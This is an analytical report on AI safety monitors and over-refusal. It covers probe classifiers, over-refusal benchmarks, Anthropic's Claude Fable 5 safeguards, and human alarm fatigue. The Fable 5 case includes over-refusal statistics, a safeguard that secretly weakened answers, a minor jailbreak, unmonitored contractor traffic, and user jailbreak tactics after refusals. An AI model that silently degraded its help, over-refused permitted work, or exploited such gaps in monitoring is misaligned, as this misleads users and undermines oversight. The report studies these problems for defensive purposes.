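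Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal activity is harder than manipulating its output. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that a cascade of a probe and a language model beat either alone at a range of computing budgets, but that wording could mislead the probes. Certain words set them off in trivial situations, and humor could lower the score of a serious one. Ethical-sounding language could also mislead them, as when a prompt advocated "responsible money laundering".

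More elaborate probes may reduce such mistakes by using more context. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one at Reflection AI to detect users who use its Beam model for hacking. It has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory from token to token, so its score for a command can depend on what the user asked for earlier. The researchers divided more than a million pieces of training data by request, action or explanation and labeled each piece separately, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request but not a refusal of it.

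Researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult collection. They counted by session because one high score anywhere in a session is enough to interrupt the user's work. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in new sessions, while a separate language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% by reading the text. Running the probe on an additional chip slowed the service by only 0.6%.

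The probe was the better and cheaper monitor in this test, although studies usually find that probes need a language model to back them up. The 93.1% figure does leave out doubtful pieces, because the labeling system marked a piece as harmful only when all its lines of reasoning agreed. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that outside red-teamers had developed against Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The red-teamers had adapted to Beam's own defenses but had no chance to adapt to the probe.

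### Measuring over-refusal

The refusal rate on real traffic measures what most users experience, but only the company running the service can collect it. It also averages over many requests that no classifier would mistake for dangerous. Outside researchers instead use collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and call each refusal an over-refusal.

XSTest (2023) contains short questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. OR-Bench (2024) is larger and covers ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a language model to label each response to these questions as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which avoids the question without openly declining. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

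Leading models now do so well on XSTest that it barely distinguishes between them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (August 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several collections of prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder collection from 2025.

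Jordan also separated refusals by the model from blocks by the company's classifier. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusals. These prompts are much more likely to cause false alarms than ordinary requests, so the classifier could block 17.4% of them and still have a very low false-alarm rate on real traffic. The 17.4% rate better reflects the experience of people whose work regularly involves sensitive subjects.

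*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. On the harmless prompts alone, Opus refused 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 41.7%. The researchers used only 12 harmless prompts, submitting each five times, so a different set could change the exact percentages considerably.

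The results also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. One alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%. A model that answers everything never over-refuses, so an over-refusal score is informative only alongside a miss rate on dangerous prompts.

### When a false alarm spoils correct work

A monitor can also send its alarms to the model instead of blocking it, so that the model can reconsider. False alarms might then do little harm, since a model that has done nothing wrong could check its work and carry on. Theron (2026) tested this approach on mathematics problems in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*.

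Four small open models solved problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron stopped them partway, either just after their first mistake or when every step so far was correct, then replaced the stated confidence with 10% and let them continue. Comparison runs continued from the same point with a stated confidence of 95%.

The low figure helped after a mistake. Phi-4, for instance, then reached the right answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% after the high figure. But when the work was correct, the low figure reduced Phi-4's success rate from 93.8% to 75.7%. The models often abandoned sound reasoning because of unfounded doubt.

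Whether such alarms help overall depends on their precision, the share that point to real mistakes. Let G be the gain from an alarm after a mistake and L the loss from an alarm after correct work. With precision π, the average effect of an alarm is πG − (1 − π)L. This is positive when

π > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. The formula has the same form as the cost rule, with L as the cost of a false alarm and G as the harm that a correct alarm averts. Theron repeated the experiment with an added instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%, and the last column gives the break-even precision for that version:

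| Model | Gain after a mistake (points) | Loss after correct work (points) | Break-even precision | Break-even precision with instruction to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% | 20.5% |

The same monitor could therefore help one model and harm another. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong and a monitor catches 95% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, its precision is about 68%, which is high enough to help every model in the table except Mistral with the added instruction. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, similar to that of Redwood's filter, precision falls to about 30%, and the alarms would do more harm than good in six of the eight cases.

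These thresholds are probably too low for real monitors. Theron placed each correct alarm at the first mistake, while a real monitor might notice a mistake only several steps later. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that makes its first mistake at step six has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without one. Larger models and models trained to reason may be better at dismissing false alarms, but Theron did not test any. The 20.5% figure for Phi-4 is especially uncertain, because the loss it is based on was not statistically significant.

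## A deployed case: Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model to date. Since April, it had limited an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because that model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic now believed its classifiers were strong enough for a general release, and it deliberately tuned them to flag too much. Over the next five months, it made them stricter once, after an order from the US government, and then narrowed them in several steps.

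### The classifiers and the fallback

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas. The cybersecurity classifier covers writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. The biology and chemistry classifier initially flagged most requests in those fields. The third classifier looks for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on large numbers of Claude's answers.

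Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, which relies on such shells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

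Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the cybersecurity check as a cascade modeled on Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe as the first stage and a separate language model as the second. Anthropic trained the system mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thought these tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

In Claude's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason code unless they have set up a fallback. A false alarm might therefore give an app user a slightly weaker answer but stop a developer's program.

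Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the other sessions.

### The safety margin

The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately flags, is useful because a classifier's scores are imprecise. A dangerous request that scores somewhat lower than it should will still be flagged.

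Suppose that dangerous requests score 80 on average, harmless programming requests score 30, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 60, the classifier misses 2.3% of dangerous requests and flags 0.13% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 50, it misses 0.13% and flags 2.3%. If harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, the lower threshold adds a million false alarms for every miss it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least a million times as bad as a false alarm.

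After the launch, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifier is supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
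| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from some blocks in the safety margin |

Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic blocks their requests by policy, so it doesn't count these blocks as classifier errors. But the testers are doing harmless work, so for them a block is still a false alarm. As long as the policy stays the same, neither a narrower safety margin nor a more accurate classifier would prevent these blocks.

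Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime only in who is doing the work and who authorized it. A tester and a criminal could send exactly the same request, and no classifier that reads only the exchange could then tell them apart, as with Xu's indistinguishable transcripts.

### Earlier release or narrower classifiers

Anthropic's main argument for the broad classifiers was that they let most people use Fable 5 sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

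The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz thought the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using it 100% of the time. He was annoyed that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss its own system card, but he had not otherwise triggered the classifiers.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose Fable 5 is worth one unit more than Opus 4.8 per month of use, and a fallback loses that advantage. Releasing it at once with a 5% fallback rate gives 11.4 units over a year, while waiting two months for a classifier with a 1% fallback rate gives 9.9. Even a biologist who doesn't benefit from the early release is no worse off, provided that Anthropic narrows the classifiers as quickly after a launch as before one.

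The calculation leaves out misses. An early release also gives attackers extra weeks to look for ways past the classifiers. A wide margin reduces this risk but does not remove it. The case for releasing early therefore depends much more on the miss rate than on how many harmless users Anthropic inconveniences.

Many critics complained instead that the classifiers seemed to react to a request's subject more than its purpose. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had handed routine work to Opus 4.8. According to the article, reposted on longform.social, this work included incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these fallbacks probably affected work it meant to allow. However, Lee was describing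 initial tests and did not measure how often this happened.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that the overblocking in biology became a running joke. One person joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users said the safeguards had stopped harmless sessions partway through a task. Within days of the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users considered the safeguards too broad.

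### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping other companies develop advanced language models. It covered work such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Anthropic feared that faster AI development elsewhere could produce dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore them.

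Unlike the other safeguards, this one was hidden. According to a passage from the original system card, which a reader copied to Hacker News, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". A researcher could therefore receive deliberately worse help and mistake it for the best Fable 5 could do.

The programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over the policy. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers. By June 11, two days after the launch, the revised system card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

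Hiding a safeguard makes each false alarm more harmful. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, try another model or report the mistake. Without a notice, the user may spend hours on a poor answer or draw a false conclusion from it. Anthropic would also receive fewer complaints about false alarms and have less evidence for correcting the classifier. Visible flags help attackers learn what triggers the safeguard, but in this case hiding them also misled people doing harmless research.

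### The export-control order

On Friday, June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8 and several others could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic considered the method a minor jailbreak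 that had reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behavior. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic gave no figure for that increase. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5's score on the Apex Sway benchmark fell by about 10 points from June. The score alone can't show how much of that drop came from fallbacks, so it is weak evidence of how much the classifier reduced performance.

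If Anthropic's account is right, the cost rule does little to justify the change. A flagged request went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable 5 would have averted almost no harm. The government may have worried that the technique could reveal more dangerous abilities, but it gave no specific details in its letter. The change is easier to explain by the harm to Anthropic, since all users had lost the product for more than two weeks after one reported bypass. A developer that risks such a shutdown has good reason to widen its safety margin even where a miss would do little direct harm.

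The 99% figure also covers only one known technique. Measuring how often the system still misses attacks would require new ones, as with a backup list.

### Narrower biology and cybersecurity blocks

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules defining allowed and blocked content, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now get Fable 5's help interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and health professionals could use it for more clinical work.

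Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that useful and dangerous work can be hard to separate in these fields. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom.

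The size of the reduction suggests how imprecise the first classifier was. If the new classifier missed no more dangerous requests than the old one, about 85% of the old biology fallbacks were triggered by requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. But some of the reduction could have come from additional misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is not a measured miss rate.

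An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks by a smaller percentage. If biology caused half of all fallbacks, the total would fall by 42.5%. If it caused a tenth, as it might in a product used mainly by programmers, the total would fall by 8.5%.

Anthropic released the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1 with a narrower cybersecurity policy. Anthropic's changes reduced false positives by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The new model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

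One important change was to let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the form a user wants to search gives the classifier some evidence of their purpose. This evidence will sometimes be misleading, because defenders also examine compiled programs and much source code is public.

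Anthropic had also widened the safety margin, because the new model was better at hacking. A more accurate classifier or a change of policy can allow both a wider margin and fewer false positives. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't supposed to block that use, so intentional blocks on penetration testers don't count. A 60% drop in false positives therefore doesn't mean that harmless security work triggers 60% fewer blocks.

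To test the effect on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from earlier Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This is better evidence than a fall in the overall fallback rate because it covers only defensive sessions. However, if the language model mistook a disguised attack for defensive work, the test would count a correct alarm as a false one.

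Anthropic also had to decide which model should answer flagged requests. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so harmless users got better answers. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 couldn't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. But on most interfaces, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 still went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's test results suggest that this was because Opus 5 would have given attackers much of the help that the classifier was supposed to deny them. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

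### Verified access

Because the same request can come from a defender or a criminal, Anthropic also began checking who was asking. At launch, it gave organizations that protect important software access to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned a separate program that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for a small number of biology researchers. Security professionals could apply to its Cyber Verification Program to use Opus 4.8 for dual-use work.

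Verification helps by lowering the base rate of attackers. Suppose attackers are 100 times as likely as harmless users to ask for an exploit. If one ordinary user in 10,000 is an attacker, an ordinary user who asks for an exploit has about a 1% chance of being an attacker. If only one verified user in a million is an attacker, a verified user who makes the same request has about a 0.01% chance. When a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.1%, so the developer should block the ordinary user and allow the verified one.

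The benefit depends on how well the developer checks applicants. An attacker who gets through faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary user, so a program with weak checks could do more harm than a wide safety margin prevents. But with strict checks, harmless users who can't prove their credentials will remain blocked.

Anthropic has also tried restricting what a model is used for instead of who can use it. Its Claude Security product, available to all Enterprise plan customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes for a person to review. The company can benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without getting direct access to a model that will write exploits on request.

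This division had become standard by November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programs.

### What the fallback rate measures

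Anthropic's figure of under 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused, because Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions, and one session can contain many requests. If each request in a 20-request session has an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of such sessions will contain at least one fallback. With a 0.05% chance of refusing each exchange, Constitutional Classifiers++ would interrupt about 1% of sessions of the same length.

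Long technical tasks also have more chances to set off a false alarm than short conversations do. Citing Anthropic's system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench triggered a fallback. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A developer who uses Fable 5 for similar work might see fallbacks far more often than the average user, while someone using it to edit essays might never see one.

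The fallback rate includes correct alarms as well as false ones. But because attacks are so rare, it is probably a good estimate of the share of sessions with a false alarm, if the blocks Anthropic makes on purpose are counted as false alarms. It doesn't measure misses, because it counts a session in which the classifier missed an attack the same way as a harmless one.

A fallback can also hide false alarms from tests of over-refusal. On a set of sensitive but harmless prompts, Fable 5 with its classifiers on refused 0.01%, compared with 0.03% for Mythos 5. The broad classifiers seem to have added no refusals, but a request they wrongly flag presumably doesn't count as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it. To measure false alarms in a system with a fallback, testers need to record which model answered each request.

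### The closest figures to a miss rate

The most informative figure for Fable 5 comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working exploits. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts and missed 0.7%. Mythos 5, without these safeguards, had gained full control of the test program for more than half of the flaws, so the requests in this test could produce something dangerous.

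The 410 attempts were ten at each of 41 flaws, so the test may provide closer to 41 independent examples. Even a perfect result on 41 examples would show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. All the flaws were also in one program, so they can't represent every type of attack.

The safeguards flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average. A turn is one step of the model's work, and each attempt could last up to 300 turns. Fable 5 had therefore often done some of the work before the flag. The risk this poses depends on how useful an unfinished exploit would be to an attacker, which the share of attempts flagged doesn't measure.

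For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers on harmful examples from every category it meant to block. Anthropic says the classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they flag essentially all of the examples. The result shows the narrower policy didn't open an obvious gap in those categories, but a saturated test can't show whether a later version is better.

Neither result measures how often the classifiers miss requests from someone trying to evade them. In another test, an automated attacker could undo its last steps whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. The 5% counts tasks on which the attacker eventually succeeded, possibly after many correct blocks, so it is not the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also considered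 some of the tasks simple enough to have harmless uses.

All of these figures come from prepared tests, and the miss rate on real traffic could differ. To investigate real traffic, Anthropic kept all exchanges with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that reviewers could look for false alarms, new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The policy was a problem for business customers who didn't want Anthropic to hold their data. With Fable 5.1, the company announced a system that would instead keep the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

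### Contractor traffic without a classifier

A classifier's miss rate covers only the traffic it reads. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biology classifiers had not run on a large body of traffic from earlier models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) gives the report's main findings. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges through platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models.

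The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached any misuse review system. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating prepared answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have gotten a job with one of those vendors before April 2026.

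If a share u of dangerous exchanges never reaches the classifier, and the classifier misses a share m of the rest, then

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

Suppose the classifier misses 1% of the dangerous exchanges it reads, but 5% of all dangerous exchanges bypass it. The overall miss rate is then 5.95%. Lowering the classifier's threshold until it missed nothing would reduce that rate only to 5%, and would add false alarms in the traffic it checks. Dangerous exchanges could also go unchecked much more often than ordinary ones, because an attacker who knew about the gap would have a strong reason to use it.

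Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from other red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. The results make it less likely that misuse was widespread, but Sonnet 5 could have missed dangerous conversations. Even a perfect search would have come too late to stop a contractor from using a dangerous answer.

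Random audits of logged traffic, a usual way to check a monitor, would have missed the gap because the contractors' exchanges weren't in the logs. Planting known dangerous requests, another usual check, would have found it only if Anthropic had sent some through the contractors' platforms, where none would have been blocked.

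## What false alarms do to users and reviewers

A monitor that flags every dangerous exchange can still prevent nothing if the people who see its alarms have stopped taking them seriously. A false alarm denies users an answer or interrupts their work, and some of them reword the request, give up or switch to another product. Reviewers have to judge flagged cases that are mostly harmless, and they may start clearing them without much thought. A programmer whose AI agent keeps asking for permission to run commands is both a user and a reviewer.

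### What users do after a refusal

Many people complained about Claude Fable 5's false alarms, but complaints don't show how most users react. An AI company can't easily test this with an experiment, because it would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used old chat logs instead. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers a nearly identical prompt in another. If the two users then behave differently, the refusal is the likely reason.

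Kireyev studied logs of 15 models from 2023 to 2025, using only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Some models appeared with two groups of users, and 13 combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop also depended on who was using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts.

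When Kireyev compared similar prompts sent to the small open model Koala-13b, users were 3 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts gave a gap of 21 points, which exaggerates the damage from refusals because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not they get an answer.

Most users who stayed after a refusal tried again. Of the non-empty replies to a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request. Another 20% used jailbreak tactics, such as asking the model to play a character, compared with only 6.5% of replies to an answer. Rewording is so common after a refusal that it is weak evidence of an attack, though some of these users probably did want something harmful. Each new attempt also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

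In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often gave the answer it had refused. This works because the model's refusals are partly random. It would probably work less well against a separate classifier, which normally gives the same input the same score, so users it blocks may be more likely to reword or leave.

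Experiments on satisfaction suggest that people dislike refusals even more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI system. Everyone saw both correct and deliberately false answers, and most also saw two or four refusals. People recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

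Giving a short reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised the score from 1.23 to 1.91 for people who saw two refusals. For people who saw four, the score rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. An explanation may soften an occasional false alarm but do little for someone who sees them often. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, though, and people may respond differently when told that their question looks dangerous.

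*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied safety refusals by giving 480 people questions to ask a chatbot, along with a harmless or malicious reason for asking each one. People preferred a full answer to every kind of refusal, and the reason they were assigned made almost no difference. A partial answer, which gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it, caused less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. But users aren't told that anything is missing, so they could mistake a partial answer for the model's best effort, as with the safeguard that Anthropic at first hid from users of Fable 5.

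Users can also take their questions elsewhere. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and found that models were much less likely to win when they refused on ethical grounds. According to Kireyev, such refusals cut a model's share of wins from 36% to 8%. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used similar votes to estimate how refusals affect competition. They concluded that the stricter policies of proprietary models let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

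Votes on single answers are only indirect evidence that people switch models, because they don't measure whether people cancel their subscriptions. If people do switch, some of the requests that a strict monitor turns away go to models with fewer safeguards. How much that matters depends on what those models can do.

### Clinicians who override alerts

Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts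 in two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

Doctors have good reason to override many alerts, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them. For example, a doctor may already know that a patient has taken two drugs together without trouble. Experts who examined the overrides in Poly and colleagues' review judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

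Two of the studies show how misleading the override rate can be. In an intensive care unit, clinicians overrode 97% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and a pharmacist judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors treating outpatients overrode only 78% of such alerts, but just 29% of their overrides were appropriate. So the intensive care clinicians wrongly overrode about 12% of all kidney alerts, and the outpatient doctors about 55%. An AI company that wants to know whether its reviewers are still paying attention likewise needs to measure how often they clear real cases, not just how often they clear cases overall.

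Wrong overrides can hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies examined this, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

Bedside monitors in intensive care sound an alarm whenever a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves its normal range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of these alarms were false and nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. People who hear too many alarms become less responsive to them, which is called alarm fatigue. American health authorities have attributed deaths to it.

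Other estimates are very different. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9% properly signaled a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. The studies may have measured different things. An alarm for a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds is accurate, but the nurse has nothing to do. AI monitors raise similar alarms when a harmless user makes a request that does fall into a restricted category.

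Training helped nurses only modestly in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and to 53% afterwards, for example by silencing an alarm or switching it off without looking for the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, reviewed 13 articles and found that frequent alarms also harm nurses physically and psychologically.

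### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can miss real cases even if false alarms don't annoy them. People searching for something rare miss it more often than they would if it were common, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a working breast cancer clinic. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms in the clinic did. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that they were in a study. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%) in the clinic, but only 12% in the single session. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the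 clinic, so the signs of those seven were clearly visible.

The two conditions differed in more than how common cancer was. For instance, finding a cancer in the later session couldn't help a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists try less hard in that session, but they did better in it. A cleaner comparison was impossible because the researchers couldn't raise the cancer rate among a real clinic's patients to 50%.

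Psychologists describe such decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell real cases from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a real case, which makes it the human equivalent of a classifier's threshold. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity = z(share of real cases caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

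criterion = −½ × [z(share of real cases caught) + z(false-alarm rate)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller than estimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

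A change in the criterion doesn't seem to fully explain the radiologists' results in the clinic. Their false-alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, but the formulas imply that it would have fallen to about 10% if they had only become more reluctant to report cancer. Something else may have made it harder to tell cancer from healthy cases in the clinic, although the study had only 50 healthy cases, so the difference could partly be chance.

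Rarity does not always have this effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for cancerous blood cells. When participants were told after each image whether they had been right, which repeatedly confirmed how rare the cells were, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report them. Without this feedback, neither group's reluctance changed significantly. An experiment on spotting road hazards had a similar result. These findings count against a simple "cry wolf" account, in which a long run of harmless cases is enough to make people stop responding.

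People may learn that real problems are rare even without immediate feedback. Radiologists seldom find out right away whether they were right, but they already know that cancer is rare. Someone who reviews an AI monitor's flags will probably learn that real problems are rare too, especially if each case turns out within minutes to have been harmless.

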